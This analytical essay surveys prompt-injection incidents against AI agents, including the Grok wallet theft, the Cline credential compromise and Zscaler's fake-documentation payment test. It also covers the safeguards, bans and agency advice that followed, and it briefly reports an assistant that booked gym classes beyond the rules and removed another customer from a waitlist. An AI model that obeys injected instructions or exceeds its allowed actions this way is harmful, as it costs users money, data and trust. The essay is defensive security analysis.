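The clearest confirmed theft happened in May 2026. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) records that an attacker used a message on X to trick two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into transferring cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that about 80% of the money has been returned, according to Bankr, the service behind the wallet, and that the rest is in dispute. The lasting loss may therefore be $30,000 to $40,000.

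Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI, Grok's maker, administered the wallet and that Grok's account on X controlled it entirely. So a chatbot that any stranger could write to could spend the money. A limit on the size of transfers would have reduced the loss.

In February 2026, an attacker used prompt injection to reach users of Cline, an AI coding tool. Cline had an AI agent that sorted problem reports from the public. According to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), the attacker put an instruction in one of these reports and obtained the credential Cline used to publish its software. The attacker then released an altered version that secretly installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, with full access to the user's system. The altered version was downloaded about 4,000 times in the eight hours before it was withdrawn.

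The number of people harmed is less certain, because one person can account for several downloads and the added program wasn't malware. The attack could have been far worse with a different program. In a statement in the AI Incident Database, the researcher who discovered the weakness reports testing it only on a copy of Cline's project, so someone else must have carried out the real attack.

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that Cline cancelled the stolen credential and stopped using long-lived ones for publishing. Cline also removed the agent that had sorted problem reports, instead of trying to make its model more resistant to prompt injection. Sorting reports is useful, but people can do it, and Cline evidently did not think the agent was worth the risk.

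Researchers have found other attacks without confirmed victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One website posed as software documentation and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence. The other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. When Zscaler tested the first site on its own agent with 26 different models, four made the payment. The magazine doesn't report any payments by real users' agents. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found an injection aimed at software that reviews adverts. If it worked, the victims would be people who saw a fraudulent advert, and they might never learn that an AI system had approved it.

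Criminals can now buy tools for making prompt injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* found subscriptions advertised from about $150 a month for tools that plant instructions in emails, documents, calendar invitations and web pages. But Proofpoint had not seen criminals use such techniques regularly or on a large scale. That finding is more credible because the company sells email security and would gain from customers' alarm.

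### How the losses compare with email fraud

Business email compromise cost victims who complained to the FBI $3.05 billion in 2025. The theft from Grok's wallet was less than 1/15,000 of that, even at the higher estimate. It was slightly larger than the average loss in a business email compromise case, and most of the money was later returned.

This comparison doesn't show that agents are thousands of times safer than email. The FBI total covers a year of complaints, while the Grok figure comes from a single incident that became public. Neither the web scans nor the security companies' reports estimate total losses from injection. Victims may also not know that an injection caused their loss, and might report it as an ordinary hacked account. The harm from stolen documents and altered software is even harder to measure in dollars.

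Email also has far more users, and they have had decades to move their business onto it. A fair comparison would divide the losses by the number of people exposed or, better, by the number of messages and pages that agents handled while able to do harm. Nobody outside the companies can do that calculation. The evidence shows only that known losses from injection were still very small in 2026 compared with those from email fraud.

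### Why confirmed harm may be low

One explanation is that few agents have had enough access to be worth attacking. If so, losses should grow as more people let agents spend money and read private files, even if each agent is no easier to fool. The first systems attacked should be unusual ones that already had such powers, which fits Grok's wallet and Cline's publishing credential. EchoLeak fits less well, because Copilot had access to companies' emails and documents, yet Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

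Attackers may also have had little reason to try prompt injection. Proofpoint guesses that criminals won't change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Google adds that injection used to seem difficult and that hijacked AI systems often failed to carry out the attacker's orders. If so, criminals will first add injections to scams they already run, because that takes little extra work. The fake documentation site did this, trying to cheat human programmers as well as agents. Losses could then rise quickly once agents get better at finishing tasks or email fraud gets harder. Low losses would not be evidence that agents are safe, because few attackers would have seriously tried to exploit them.

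Poor detection would mean that attacks have done more harm than is known. An agent can leak a document and still finish its user's task, as GPT-5 usually did when Nguyen and colleagues attacked it. The victim of a theft like ShadowLeak might have no record of it. If poor detection is the main explanation, old thefts should come to light later through leaked files or investigations, and most should involve data instead of money. Large thefts of money would be harder to miss, although the victims might blame something else. The known cases should also come mainly from places where outsiders can see what happened. Both confirmed attacks fit, since Grok's tokens moved on a public blockchain and Cline's altered software was on a public download site.

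The most encouraging possibility is that the defences work. Makers would then be blocking many serious attacks, losses would stay low as agents spread, and most of the harm would fall on products with weak models or loose limits. Some evidence supports this. Commercial models rarely followed the injections that Khodayari and colleagues had collected, 22 of the 26 models Zscaler tested did not make the fraudulent payment, and Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before any known attack. But the scans found very few serious attempts on the open web, so there may have been little for the defences to block. Makers may be stopping many more attacks in private inboxes, which the scans couldn't cover.

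Weak incentives and a shortage of valuable targets currently fit the evidence best, because they explain both the scarcity of serious attempts and the low losses, while working defences explain only the low losses. Whichever explanation is right, poor detection could be hiding some harm, and a low count of victims doesn't rule that out.

Agent makers could publish how many prompt injections their agents encounter in normal use, how many they block and how many they later find to have succeeded. Many blocked attacks would suggest that the defences work, while few would suggest that criminals have yet to try. Mail providers already publish such figures for phishing. Like those figures, the makers' counts would omit unnoticed attacks, but they would still show whether attackers had started to target agents seriously.

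## What companies, customers and authorities have chosen to do

Companies that sell AI agents can see attacks that outsiders can't, so their product decisions are evidence of how serious they think prompt injection is. The evidence is imperfect because they also want to sell agents. But a company that warns about a risk and then gives its agent more access has shown that it values the added access more than avoiding the risk. The actions of customers and governments are also evidence of how serious they think the problem is.

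### OpenAI closed Atlas but kept its agent

OpenAI launched the Atlas browser for Mac users worldwide in October 2025, with agent mode as a preview for some paying customers (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*). By the end of the month, 27.7% of enterprises had at least one employee using it, according to figures from the security company Cyberhaven in TechIntelPro's *Cyberhaven Reports Rapid Corporate Adoption of ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). A company with thousands of employees counts toward that figure even if only one of them tried the browser.

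In July 2026 OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August. Atlas was the only product on which the University of Washington researchers had demonstrated a complete theft between websites. The shutdown differed from Flash's because OpenAI kept offering the agent in other products. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed users to a new ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported that the app has a built-in browser that can log in to accounts and download files. OpenAI also added a cloud browser that lets agents complete tasks on its servers.

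The reason OpenAI gave was that it was merging ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding tool Codex into one app. Its notice to users mentions security only to warn them against staying on a browser that might stop receiving updates. OpenAI may have had other reasons, but prompt injection is unlikely to have been the main one, because OpenAI moved the same abilities into its main product.

The Chrome extension may even expose more people. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser* says Chrome users can get ChatGPT's help without switching browsers. Verdent's guide to the extension says it works inside the user's real Chrome session, so it can act on any service where the user is logged in. Atlas users had to log in to their accounts again or import their data, but people who install the extension have usually been logged in to their accounts for years. The cloud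 browser should be safer in this respect because it runs remotely, but a user who logs in to a bank there gives the agent access to that account too.

OpenAI closed its Atlas browser, but people kept the risky agent. The closure is therefore poor evidence that such agents are being replaced as Flash was. When browser makers removed Flash, the risky software was gone and people could still watch their videos.

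### Limits in the products people use

Anthropic has described its limits in unusual detail. Its Chrome extension, now called Claude in Chrome, has three modes, which Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* explains:

- In "Manually approve", Claude asks the user before each action. An older version of the side panel instead asks the user to approve a plan, then lets Claude work within it.
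- In "Automatically approve", Claude checks each action for signs of injection or data theft. It blocks actions that look unsafe and sometimes stops to ask the user.
- In "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't stop to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

The newer side panel, which Anthropic is extending to more subscribers, uses automatic approval by default. With this setting, a model usually decides whether an action is safe, so the safeguard is not deterministic.

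Anthropic also lists actions that Claude may not take in any mode, such as buying things, creating accounts and permanently deleting files. Ordinary code could enforce some of these rules, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it uses such code or relies on Claude's training. The rule against "completing instructions from emails or web content" would be very hard to enforce with code, because no code can reliably recognise such instructions. Taken literally, this rule would also stop Claude from following a council's directions to its parking permit form, so Claude presumably has to judge which instructions the rule is meant to cover.

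Some limits depend on the website. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists adult sites and known sources of pirated content as blocked, and Claude must ask before opening a financial site. Code can enforce a list like this, but Anthropic admits that its lists are probably incomplete. A company's administrators can also restrict Claude to sites they have approved.

Logins have a stronger, optional safeguard. Users can connect Claude to the password manager 1Password, which fills in the login itself, so the password never reaches the model. An injection then can't make Claude reveal the password, but it could still make Claude misuse the account after login.

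OpenAI offers a stricter limit called Lockdown Mode, which it described as "deterministic" in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. At that time, it was available only to organisations on certain plans. OpenAI later offered it on all plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reported.

Lockdown Mode is meant to stop the last step of a data theft. For example, an attacker might inject an instruction for ChatGPT to open a web address that ends with the user's account number. Opening the live page would send that number to the attacker's server. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only cached pages (previously saved copies), so the request never reaches the attacker. The setting also disables agent mode, deep research and file downloads, and restricts the apps that ChatGPT can use.

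Lockdown Mode contains the agent largely by disabling agent mode, which gives up much of what people want an agent for. It would probably have prevented the resignation letter, but the agent couldn't have handled the out-of-office reply either. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes the feature as optional and "not intended for everyone", and users can turn it off for a single chat. The feature doesn't cover network access in Codex, one of the two products OpenAI moved Atlas's browsing abilities to. It also doesn't stop injections from affecting ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it prevents every data leak.

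The table compares these limits with those in Chrome's agent and in Firefox, whose AI features do much less.

| Limit | On by default? | Deterministic? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude checks its own actions | Yes, in the newer side panel | No. A model makes the decision. |
| The user approves each of Claude's actions | No | Only in part. Code can make the request appear, but can't make anyone read it. |
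| Claude can't open certain types of site | Yes | It can be, for sites on the list |
| Claude can open only sites that a company has approved | No, except in some healthcare organisations | It can be, though approved sites can still carry strangers' text |
| Chrome's agent stays on relevant sites | Yes | Only in part, because something has to judge which sites are relevant |
| Firefox sends a page's text only after a click | Yes | Yes |
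| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | No | OpenAI calls it deterministic. It covers data theft but not misleading answers. |

The firmest limits are usually optional or found in products that do little. Most users of capable agents get default limits that depend at least partly on a model's judgment. These products are closer to tolerance than to containment, if the test is whether the maker can state the worst that a fooled agent could do.

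Anthropic has loosened at least one limit on its Chrome extension. An early version blocked financial sites by default, according to the news report *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. Claude can now open them with permission. Attacks on the early version succeeded 11.2% of the time even with safeguards, a rate Simon Willison called "catastrophic". Anthropic now reports a rate below 0.08% against a combination of known techniques. The tests may not be comparable, but the improvement is probably large.

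A company might naturally relax its limits as its model gets harder to fool. If users respond by trusting an agent with their bank accounts, each successful attack costs them more. An attack that is 100 times less likely to work but takes 100 times as much money when it does causes the same average loss. Anthropic still advises people not to use Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts, handle medical information or open work accounts containing sensitive data, though the product lets them do some of these things.

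### Do people read confirmation requests?

There is little public evidence of how often people read an agent's confirmation requests before approving them. The best indirect evidence is the San Diego hospital trial, in which most training sessions ended within seconds. Those employees had just fallen for a simulated attack, so they had more reason to pay attention than someone who gets routine requests from an agent many times a day.

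Attacks are rare, which makes them harder for users to catch. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day, and one request a year results from an injection. The user would see about 14,600 requests that year, and approving them all without reading would save a lot of time and be wrong only once.

Whether a user notices an attack also depends on what the request shows. If an agent showed the full resignation letter and the chief executive's address, even a hurried user would probably notice. A request to type into a page would reveal much less, because an agent filling in a form for the user might make the same request. In the newer side panel, Claude's requests also include an option to allow all actions on a website. Users who choose it see far fewer requests, though Claude still has to ask before downloading a file or entering sensitive information.

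Anthropic's choice of default suggests that customers dislike being interrupted. The company says automatic approval lets Claude keep working, and advises people to return to manual approval for work involving money, messages sent in their name or important files. Asking less often is sensible, because a person who sees three requests a day is more likely to read them than one who sees 40. The user then depends on the model to recognise the few actions worth asking about, though, and a successful injection might stop it from doing so. Anthropic also uses a separate classifier to check actions, but an attacker could try to fool that model too.

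Confirmation works better when code determines when the user is asked. A rule requiring approval for every payment to a new recipient would produce few requests and would apply even if an injection had completely fooled the model. The user would still have to decide whether the new recipient was genuine, as with the unpaid electricity bill.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

IT staff were considering a ban on AI browsers in November 2025, according to Hurley (2025) in *With AI browsers, IT pros consider a severe strategy*. The following month, the research firm Gartner, which advises large companies on technology, recommended that heads of security block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future" (Thurrott, *Gartner*).

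Prompt injection was only one of Gartner's reasons for telling companies to block AI browsers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* also lists the loss of company data to AI services, agents that book the wrong flights, and employees who have an agent complete their security training for them. Gartner thought it would take years to understand the risks, and thought it unlikely that anyone would eliminate them all. Its report is titled *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, but Gartner added that cautious organisations might need to keep the ban for longer.

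According to Thurrott, Gartner's definition covered any browser with an AI sidebar and the ability to act for the user. Thurrott argued that this already included Microsoft's Edge, which comes with Windows, and that Chrome was moving toward meeting the definition too. A company that followed the advice strictly would therefore have had to disable features in ordinary browsers, not just keep employees from installing new ones. The definition also groups Atlas with Edge, which was among the safer products in the University of Washington's tests.

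The main reply was that a ban would come too late. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* argued that agents were already built into Microsoft 365, Slack, Zoom and other office software: "You can ban Comet and Atlas, but you cannot ban Microsoft." It also predicted that employees would find ways around any ban. The article recommends products from companies that sell AI security tools, so its advice on what customers should buy instead isn't neutral.

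Blocking agentic browsers leaves other agents in place. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, and a ban on the Atlas browser wouldn't have protected anyone from it. A ban still reduces a company's exposure, because an office assistant can reach the company's documents and email, while an agentic browser can also act on any website where an employee is logged in. Companies can also turn off some features in software they can't do without.

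Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, objected more mildly. Malik told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last, and recommended assessing the AI service behind each browser. OpenAI's replacement of Atlas with a desktop app and a Chrome extension supports this, since a company that had blocked Atlas by name would have had to block those too.

### What customers did next

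There is no good count of how many organisations followed Gartner's advice, but related surveys suggest that agents kept spreading. In May and June, before the advice, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders and found that 75% were trying out, deploying or already using some form of agent. Only 15% were considering fully autonomous agents, which work without human oversight.

Data from after the advice are less direct. *Securing AI Usage Starts in the Browser* (Knuth, 2026), from the research firm Omdia, reports a survey of 400 IT and security professionals in North America. In it, 92% said their organisations let employees use public generative AI applications. Letting someone ask a chatbot a question is much less risky than letting an agent use the company's accounts, so many of these organisations might still block agentic browsers. Google, which sells browser security to companies,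 commissioned the survey.

Some companies may not know which agents they are allowing to run. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells identity software, found that only 47% of heads of security felt confident they could identify every agent in their organisation. A company cannot easily enforce a ban on agents it has not found, so a survey of bans could overstate how well they work.

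Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports that 90% of leaders say they are deploying agents faster than their security teams can evaluate or govern them, and that 98% of organisations have had a disruptive incident involving an agent. Rubrik, which sells data security software, supported the research. Agents can also cause disruption through ordinary mistakes, so the 98% figure doesn't measure how common prompt injection is. If the survey is even roughly right, companies have kept adding agents despite having trouble with them, as one would expect if they tolerate the risks of agents as they do those of email.

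### What the authorities advise

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies told organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Months earlier, the technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, had argued that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

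In one of their scenarios, a company gives an agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that it can approve purchases. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's permissions. The records look normal because a trusted agent made every change. The weakness is how much access the company granted, and the attack would work whether it began with a prompt injection or an ordinary software flaw.

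Most of the agencies' remedies are forms of containment, such as giving each agent the least access it needs, separating the agents that read from those that act, and requiring human approval for actions that are serious or hard to undo. Until standards and testing improve, the agencies want organisations to prioritise limiting and reversing damage over efficiency.

The agencies also advise that the people who design or run a system, rather than the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action. Anthropic partly follows this advice by deciding in advance that some actions need approval. For all other actions, in automatic mode, Claude judges when to ask. The default setting of a widely available product therefore goes against part of what the five governments' agencies had advised.

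The agencies discuss replacing agents only briefly. They suggest that organisations consider other solutions for repetitive work, including eliminating low-value processes, since these may be less risky than an agent. Using a form to set an out-of-office reply is a similar alternative. The agencies don't propose withdrawing agents from the market.

Later statements also encouraged careful use. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep exploring and adopting AI. The UK's centre told organisations to start small and plan for failure, according to a reprint in New Business. In August, with no attacker involved, an AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian authorities responded with a reminder to be careful (GovTech Review, *ASD says beware of AI agents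 taking unexpected actions*, 2026). Little was at stake, so their response is weak evidence of how they would respond to a large theft.

NIST's work on agents was at an earlier stage. In a 2026 request for information, it asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, which is a step towards guidance. The six agencies refer readers to NIST's general documents on AI risk and network security, and describe the relevant standards for agents as immature.

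Organisations can ignore all of this advice. But a cautious head of security can cite it when refusing a request, and it might influence what a court or an insurer later considers reasonable.

### Who could switch agents off

Agents are easier to switch off than Flash was, at least technically. OpenAI gave Atlas users about 30 days' notice, while Adobe gave Flash users nearly three and a half years. The most capable agents depend on models that run on their makers' servers, so a maker can disable every copy of its agent at once without waiting for anyone to update a browser. Nobody could disable all agents this way, because some people run open models on their own computers with open-source software such as BrowserOS.

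Companies have a stronger financial reason to keep AI agents than browser makers had to keep Flash. Google, Mozilla and Microsoft didn't earn money from Flash when they phased it out, but Google and Microsoft now build their own agents into their browsers, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to theirs. Each of these four companies would lose some business by withdrawing its agents, and more if its rivals kept theirs.

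Google could also stop accepting the Chrome extensions that OpenAI and Anthropic offer for their agents. These are outside software running in someone else's browser, much as Flash once was. In Omdia's survey, 88% of respondents' organisations formally supported Chrome, so Google's rivals would lose an important route to customers. But Google has its own agent in Chrome, so banning the others would look more like an attack on competitors than a safety measure. It would also send some users to OpenAI's desktop app, which Google doesn't control.

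Websites might be more willing to ban agents. A bank that has to deal with fraud gains little from a customer's agent, and could prohibit agents in its terms of use. Anthropic already tells users to respect websites' restrictions on automated access. Enforcing a ban would be harder, because an agent working in the customer's own browser can look much like the customer. The bank could instead ask for a fingerprint or a code from the customer's phone before each payment to someone new. This would limit what a fooled agent could do without the bank having to detect it.

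Employers have the most immediate power, since their administrators can turn Claude in Chrome off for a whole organisation. They also have reason to use it, because a leak would harm them directly. An employer can remove an agent from its own workplace, but the agent would disappear as Flash did only if most of its customers did the same.

### Liability and insurance

Anthropic tells users that they "remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude", including purchases and messages. Courts may not fully uphold this, and national laws differ. As long as users bear the losses, a successful injection harms the agent's maker mainly by damaging its reputation.

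A company that had to compensate victims of prompt injection would have more reason to withdraw its agent, but perhaps not enough. Suppose an agent has a million subscribers who each pay $240 a year, and injection costs one in 1,000 of them $1,000 each. Compensation would take $1 million of the $240 million in revenue, and the company would probably pay it and keep selling the agent. If the average loss were $123,000, as it was for business email compromise in 2025, compensation would be $123 million, just over half of revenue.

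The maker in the second case would have a strong reason to act, but limiting payments would usually be cheaper than giving up the product. A firm cap of $1,000 on what an agent could send without separate approval would bring the bill back to around $1 million, if the approvals worked and each victim lost money only once. Liability therefore seems more likely to lead makers to limit their agents than to replace them. Assigning liability would also require settling who was at fault, which the six agencies warn can be hard to trace when several agents contribute to one decision.

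Insurers could push in the same direction by charging less to companies that restrict their agents. But an injection that worked on thousands of copies of the same agent at once would be much harder to insure than scattered losses like those from email fraud. Insurers might exclude such attacks from their policies or limit how much they would pay for any one of them. Companies would then have to decide whether they could afford the uninsured losses.

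### Regulation and large losses

Regulation has already changed the default setting of one agent. Anthropic keeps Claude in Chrome off by default in organisations that have enabled its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. If an owner turns it on, it can't open any site until the owner allows specific ones or changes the default. Most other users get a deterministic limit like this only if someone sets it up. Anthropic also excludes the product from the contract that covers its customers' protected health data.

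HIPAA protects health information regardless of how it leaks. A similar rule for payments might require a firm limit on what an agent can spend and let each maker decide how to enforce it. Because the rule would apply to every maker, a cautious company wouldn't lose customers to a careless one. It would also be easier to check than a requirement that models resist injection, because a tester can confirm a spending limit without imagining every possible attack.

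A large loss could make customers and governments act faster. Some companies might remove the agent responsible, as Cline did, if people could easily do its work another way. If customers depended on the agent, its maker would be more likely to suspend it, fix the particular weakness and restore it, much as Mozilla did with Flash in 2015.
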